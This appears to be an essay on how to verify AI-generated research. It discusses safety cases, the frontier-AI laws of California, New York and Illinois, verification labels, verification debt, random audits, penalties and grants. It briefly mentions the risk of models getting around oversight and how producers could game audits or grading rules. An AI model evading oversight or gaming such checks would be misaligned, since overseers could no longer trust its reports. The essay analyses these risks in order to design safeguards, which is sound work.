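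Engineers who build dangerous systems often use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes this wording from a standard definition. *Safety Cases* (2024) notes that six industries in the UK use them. A safety case puts the burden of production on the developer, who has to set out the whole argument, not just a list of test results.

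The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it isn't capable of serious harm. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers could already make reasonable arguments of this kind, but these would stop working as models improved. A developer would then have to argue that the model won't use its dangerous abilities to cause unacceptable harm. That argument may depend heavily on alignment research, including research by AI agents.

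Writing such a case could help with the ten papers, because the developer would have to explain how they fit together. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a technique from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. A reviewer could use the map to see that all ten papers depended on the same assumption, but only if someone had noticed that assumption and included it.

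A safety case also needs somebody other than the developer to judge it, because a burden of persuasion means little if nobody else can say that the developer has failed to meet it. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) criticizes current frameworks for letting developers choose which risks to consider, set the limits, and decide whether their own safeguards are good enough. If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer can give itself the benefit of the doubt.

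*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how a single project to build AI with broadly human abilities might use a judge outside its technical teams. The teams would have to convince the project's board that the system was safe before passing each of a series of thresholds. The board could require a stronger case for irreversible risks, such as losing control of the system. The paper concedes that a conclusive safety case for a very advanced model may be impossible before it is trained, but still recommends holding the teams to that standard.

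In *Addington*, Burger accepted a lower standard partly because people would have chances to correct a mistake. A company that had lost control of a model might get no such chance. If a model could cause that much harm, the burden should therefore stay on the developer, even if that means waiting until the research improves. Waiting can also do harm, since people go without a useful system and a less careful company may build one first, but those harms are easier to recover from than a loss of control.

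### What three American states require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that mostly require developers to explain how they manage the risk. None of these laws requires a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

The California law applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires these companies to publish a framework describing how they identify dangerous abilities, apply safeguards and decide whether to release a model. They must follow that framework and, when they release a new model, publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

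The framework also has to cover models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This matters for automated research because agents may work inside a company for months before it releases anything. The company sends the state a summary of these internal risks, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see it.

California doesn't require companies to have outsiders check any of this, though they must describe their approach to using outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. That exception would probably protect a company in the situation that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, in which everyone honestly believes an assessment that turns out to be wrong.

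The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is very similar to California's law but requires more detail in the framework. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it can operate a frontier model in the state. For this statement, the Act lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no evidence about the model.

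If a developer breaks the New York law, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The state therefore has to show that the developer broke the law, usually after the release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules. The department may therefore require more of developers later. The law firm adds that federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI could threaten both laws.

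Illinois goes further than the other two states mainly by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, but DLA Piper (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for audits. The developer chooses and hires the auditor. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

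| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Developer must publish | Framework and risk summaries | Framework and risk summaries | Framework and risk summaries |
| Developer must prove safety before release | No | No | No |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

An Illinois auditor could therefore see much of what outsiders can't, perhaps including the agents' logs. But the audit has to establish whether the developer substantially complied with the law's requirements for its framework, and how useful that is will depend on the audit's design. Suppose a developer's framework requires it to review all the alignment research before a release. The developer reviews the ten papers, finds that each one favours safety, and releases the model. The auditor could truthfully report that the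 developer had followed its framework without checking whether the ten papers rested on the same assumption.

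## Rules that shift the burden from case to case

Illinois will require an annual audit of every large developer, regardless of its record or how much depends on its research. Other rules could vary the amount of checking by claim or by producer. People could then use some machine-written findings at once, as under default trust, but would have to wait until others were checked, as under default scepticism.

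### Accepting a claim provisionally

Number theorists followed a rule of this kind when they published theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone could build on such a theorem as long as they repeated the assumption. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a larger family of functions. *The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes the proof as some 17 million lines of Lean code. Mathematicians could then drop the assumption from all those theorems, because number theorists had stated it openly.

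A label on a machine-written paper has to say more than that, because readers want to know how thoroughly somebody has checked it. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose eight levels:

| Level | What somebody has done |
|---|---|
| 0 | Noted which readers might find the paper relevant |
| 1 | Worked out what it claims and assumes |
| 2 | Checked one component, such as a lemma or a citation |
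| 3 | Audited a substantial part of the proof or method |
| 4 | Run the code that came with it |
| 5 | Recreated the results from much the same data |
| 6 | Tested the finding on new evidence |
| 7 | Used the result successfully in later work |

Each label would apply to one claim in one version of a paper, so the doctoral student could look up her lemma. Ten people who found the paper relevant couldn't outweigh one who found a gap in it. Checkers would record a verdict before they saw anyone else's, so that other verdicts didn't influence theirs. Zong and Zhang point out that researchers already do much of this checking when they read a paper or reuse its code, but the results stay in private notes.

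Somebody also has to decide which claim to check next. Zong and Zhang suggest a score that multiplies several factors, including how uncertain a claim is, how much depends on it and how little attention it has had, then divides by the cost of the check. At first, most of these numbers would be guesses. A claim that nothing depends on would score zero, however doubtful it was. The student's lemma would move up the list once other people began to use it.

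With labels, nobody has to set aside a true result while it waits for a referee, but a label helps only if readers see it. The design company ZURB describes on its blog a paper that the machine learning conference ICML singled out for attention in 2026, although one reviewer had written "I did not check all the proofs carefully". AI agents found an error in one of the paper's proofs during an event that the AI company Hugging Face organised to reproduce the conference's papers. The reviewer had labelled the paper honestly, but anyone who saw only that ICML had accepted it would have missed the warning.

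Checkers at the event also disagreed with each other. Participants tried to reproduce 2,226 papers and falsified or contested at least one claim in 23% of them, but independent teams reached opposite verdicts on the same claims in 242 papers. A label that reported only the first verdict would have misled readers of some of those papers. Zong and Zhang warn that even the word "unverified" can make a poor paper look respectable, because it suggests that the paper is waiting for serious attention. They would write "no qualified evaluation recorded" instead, which is clearer but may not make much difference to a reader in a hurry.

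### Verification debt

*Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) uses "verification debt" to mean the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a claim. In their account, an unchecked idea creates no debt while everyone treats it as only an idea, but it does once somebody uses it in a later claim or decision.

Zong and Zhang use the term more broadly, for all the unresolved claims that accumulate when papers arrive faster than people can check them. OpenAI's 419 unformalised papers were a debt under this definition on the day they appeared. Under Celik and Al-Hashimi's definition, a paper creates a debt only when someone uses it, as the student does when she puts its lemma in her thesis. This narrower definition seems more useful because it directs checkers to the papers that people are building on.

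OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over one sign error, which illustrates how a mistake spreads. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that a proof used +1 where the paper's convention required −1. With the correct sign, a count the model had taken to be zero wasn't zero, so a theorem the proof relied on no longer applied.

OpenAI found all three within a day, partly because they were in one repository. Suppose instead that two papers by other people had used the false result, two more had used each of those, and so on for five rounds. If it takes half a day to check whether each of these 62 papers still holds, their authors will spend a total of 31 days checking, even if most of the papers turn out to be fine. Checking the original result might have taken five days.

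To keep track of such debts, Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that researchers map each project's questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. The map records who or what proposed each item, whether somebody has checked it, and what depends on it, so if an assumption fails, everyone can see which conclusions to revisit. Researchers can explore freely until they reach a "decision gate", a point where the next stage depends on what they have found so far. At the gate, a named person must either have any claims that are still unchecked verified or explicitly accept the risk.

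They don't expect anyone to check everything, since that would stop research. They also admit that a polished map can make a weak argument look strong, and that a recorded check may have been superficial. Nobody has tested whether people catch more errors with such maps than with ordinary notes.

Verification debt often falls on someone other than the person who created it. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that, in office work as well as research, judges, teachers, reviewers and managers have to correct AI-written material that the sender barely checked. Labels and maps make the debt visible, but they give the producer little reason to reduce it.

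### Earning trust through random audits

A producer could earn lighter checks through a good record. An auditor picks some of its claims at random and examines them thoroughly. If a fraction e of all its claims are wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. For an error rate of 5% and 60 audits, that is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%.

A producer with an error rate of 5% or more has less than a one-in-20 chance of getting through 60 audits without an error. Sixty clean audits therefore put the error rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean audits, so 300 clean audits put the error rate below about 1%.

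If auditors find one error in 60 claims, the limit rises to almost 8%, and they would need to audit 93 claims in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 5%. The calculation also assumes that auditors catch every error. If they miss three in ten, the limit after 60 clean audits is about 7%.

The main attraction is the saving, since 60 audits at $5,000 each would cost $300,000, compared with about $2.1 million to check all 419 of OpenAI's unformalised papers. If all 60 were clean, the student could reasonably use a lemma from any of the other papers, though the engineer would still have to get his checked.

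All this holds only if future claims resemble the ones that auditors examined, and a new model can change that immediately. Suppose a company with a clean record switches to a model that gets 20% of its claims wrong, while auditors check only 5% of them because of that record. On average, the company will release 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, before an audit catches an error. A producer should therefore have to start a new record with each new model, and probably when it moves into a new field.

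A shared flaw can make even an up-to-date record worthless. Suppose an agent scores all its experiments with the same buggy program. Auditors who rerun 60 of them with that program will get matching results, all of them wrong. Ten safety papers can likewise all depend on one false assumption. A flaw can also stay hidden until the work changes. For example, the program might mishandle missing data, which none of the 60 experiments had.

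Producers can exploit the rule too. A company could build a clean record with easy lemmas and then release a doubtful result that it badly wants people to believe. Auditors could make this harder by checking more of the claims that many people use.

Audits may also make researchers more careful. Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research quality*, simulated a world in which laboratories that publish a lot produce more "child" laboratories with the same habits. Careless work is quicker, so it spreads. Without audits, 99.8% of the simulations ended up with the highest error rate the model allowed. They added random audits that could close a laboratory with many false findings and make its parent and child laboratories take more care. Auditing fewer than 2% of papers prevented the decline in most simulations. The benefit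 depends on how the other laboratories react, which Barnett and colleagues assumed rather than tested.

For some errors, auditors can check every paper instead of a sample. The program used in the Lancet study of fabricated references checked 97.1 million references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, and a journal could run a similar program on every submission.

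### When a penalty makes the producer check

An auditor could also make the producer pay for each wrong claim. If the producer cares only about money, it will check a claim before release when

audit probability × chance the claim is wrong × penalty > cost of checking.

Suppose auditors examine 10% of claims, 20% of unchecked claims are wrong, and a check costs the producer $50. For checking to save the producer money, the penalty for an error found by auditors has to exceed $50 / (0.1 × 0.2), or $2,500. With a penalty of $2,000, an unchecked claim would cost the producer $40 on average, so the producer would save $10 by not checking.

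The penalty should depend on the harm. If a wrong claim costs readers $250 on average and auditors catch one in ten, the producer should pay ten times the harm, again $2,500, for each one they catch. Its average penalty per wrong claim then equals the average harm, so it has a reason to check whenever a check would prevent more harm than it costs. A bottling company that has to pay for injuries from cracked bottles has the same incentive.

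The penalty needed to force a check rises as models improve, reaching $25,000 if only 2% of claims are wrong. But at that error rate an unchecked claim does $5 of harm on average, so charging $25,000 to force a $50 check would waste money.

Expensive checks are a bigger problem. If a check costs $5,000 and the other figures stay the same, the penalty has to exceed $250,000. OpenAI could pay that, but a mathematician with one lemma couldn't, and she would probably keep the lemma to herself. One solution is to penalise only producers who say they have checked a claim. She could then post her lemma as unchecked without risking the penalty. But OpenAI could do the same with all 419 papers, and the checking would fall to readers again. The exemption would therefore need a limit on the number of papers.

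Penalties can also discourage producers from admitting mistakes. At $250,000 per manuscript, OpenAI would have owed $750,000 for the three it withdrew on 7 October. A company facing that bill might wait to see whether anyone else noticed the sign error. A producer that promptly reports its own mistake should pay much less than one that waits for an auditor to find it, and perhaps nothing.

### Deposits, fees, rewards and grants

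A penalty doesn't work against somebody who posts a paper anonymously or has no money. A deposit does, because the producer pays it first and gets it back unless somebody shows that the claim is wrong. When curl still paid rewards, a report with a 1% chance of being right was worth about $11 on average to its sender. With a refundable deposit of $12, sending such a report would have lost money on average, while people with genuine reports would have got their deposits back.

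On Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, an operator puts down a deposit when it reports the results of a batch of transactions. The report stands unless somebody challenges it within about a week, and whoever turns out to be wrong loses their deposit. This works because a program can settle any dispute about the transactions, as the proof checker Lean could for many disputes about a proof. If two biologists disagree about a drug target, nobody can settle it within a week, and the deposit from the producer of the claim could be tied up for years.

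A submission fee applies to careful and careless papers alike, whether or not their claims are right. IJCAI-ECAI, an AI conference, set a fee of $100 per paper for 2026, waived it for papers whose authors had submitted nothing else, and promised to spend the money on its reviewers. A group with 100 papers would pay $10,000, which would at least cover a little of the work it creates. But a modest fee doesn't keep many people away. Several leading economics journals charge for submissions and still reject more than nine in ten.

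Another approach is to pay people who find errors. Donald Knuth has long offered $2.56 to the first person who finds each error in his books. Research papers take more work to check, so the money matters more. Suppose the reward for finding an error is $1,000 and each paper takes ten hours to check. If 20% of the papers are wrong, a checker earns $20 an hour on average. If only 2% are wrong, she earns $2 an hour and will probably stop looking, so the remaining errors may go unnoticed for years. ERROR, a project at the University of Bern, avoids this problem by paying people to examine published papers whatever they find, with a bonus for serious mistakes.

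AI companies have so far preferred grants. On 15 October, nine days after OpenAI's release, the Simons Foundation (2026), which funds research in mathematics and science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents OpenAI's $5 million share as a response to the mathematicians' anger. Anthropic's share is also $5 million, 凤凰网 reports, but that includes computing and access to Claude. The foundation will choose among proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI promised more information about the workshops but gave no date, so it is too early for results.

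At $5,000 a check, OpenAI's $5 million would pay for 1,000 checks, more than twice the number of unformalised papers. Much of the money will presumably go to meetings instead, where mathematicians may learn the ideas behind a proof without going through every line. The arrangement's clear advantage over the Illinois audits is that the companies don't choose who examines their work. Its main weakness is that the sum is fixed, so OpenAI could release another 722 papers without paying any more. A fee for each paper, paid into the same fund, would make the money for checking grow with the number of papers.

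### One rule and three claims

A single rule could set the amount of checking by what is at stake and how easily an outsider can check the claim. Celik and Al-Hashimi recommend something similar to individual researchers in *The Socratic PAUSE*. They say that the depth of a check should depend on the consequences of the decision, the researcher's knowledge of the field and how easily she could reverse course. They also say that she should accept a claim only for a stated use. As a rule for a whole field, this might work as follows:

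- If a check is cheap, the producer carries it out before release, whatever the stakes.
- If a check is expensive and a mistake would mostly hurt people who chose to take the risk, the claim can circulate with a label.
- If a check is expensive and a mistake could seriously harm other people, nobody acts on the claim until the producer has convinced an independent judge.

The table shows how this rule applies to a theorem with a Lean proof, a drug target that an agent found in public data, and a finding that a training method makes a model safe.

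| | Theorem | Drug target | Safety method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer supplies | Lean files and a short formal statement | Code, a list of every test, and a result on separate data | Full logs and evidence for the main assumptions |
| Use allowed at once | Any, once someone has checked the statement | Laboratory experiments | Further research |
| If the evidence doesn't settle the matter | The theorem stands | No trial in patients | No release |

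The length of a proof matters little under this rule, as the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis shows. Celik and Al-Hashimi report that independent researchers could compile all 17 million lines within hours, but they expect that understanding them may take years. A number theorist can use the theorem long before then, once somebody has checked the formal statement and its definitions.

The drug target should be treated differently at different stages. Suppose an agent searches public health data and reports that blocking a certain protein would slow a disease. In the earlier search through 1,000 pairs of variables, about 14% of the reported links were real, compared with 72% of those that passed a test on separate data. If a laboratory experiment costs $50,000 and a real target would bring a net gain of $450,000, the laboratory should go ahead whenever the chance that the target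 is real is above 10%. Even the untested finding meets that threshold, although the producer should still test it on separate data because doing so costs so little.

Neither figure would justify giving patients a drug. Another laboratory should first repeat the experiment, even if the result appeared in a respectable journal. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing* notes that several large drug companies often failed to reproduce important academic results, most of them from leading journals. It argues that a laboratory's claim to follow good procedures is useful to others only if they can verify it.

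The safety method is the hardest case, because rerunning the tests can't show how a powerful model would behave outside them. A good audit record doesn't help much, because it doesn't apply to the new model the developer wants to use the method on. Penalties don't help much either, since no company could pay for a catastrophe. The developer should therefore have to persuade somebody independent that the method works before releasing the model, and hold the model back if it can't.

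The producer of a claim shouldn't decide which treatment it gets, because the producer gains from a lenient one. A journal could decide for theorems, and funders and drug regulators could decide for drug targets. For safety methods, California, New York and Illinois have not given anyone outside the company the power to decide before release, so for now the developer would decide how its own claim is treated.

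Producers could game the rule even with an independent grader. A company might call a safety finding exploratory so that it can circulate with only a label, then cite it in a decision to release a model. To prevent that, the grader has to reassess a claim whenever someone puts it to a more serious use. A company could also split one high-stakes conclusion across ten modest papers and submit each for a low grade, or attach a Lean proof of a minor lemma to make a whole paper look easy to check.

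Graders' incentives may bias their grades. If a regulator approves a harmful drug, newspapers will probably report it, but hardly anyone notices when a good drug arrives two years late. Regulators may therefore ask for more checking than the stakes justify. A second panel could grade a random sample of the same claims and publish how often the first grader was too strict or too lenient.
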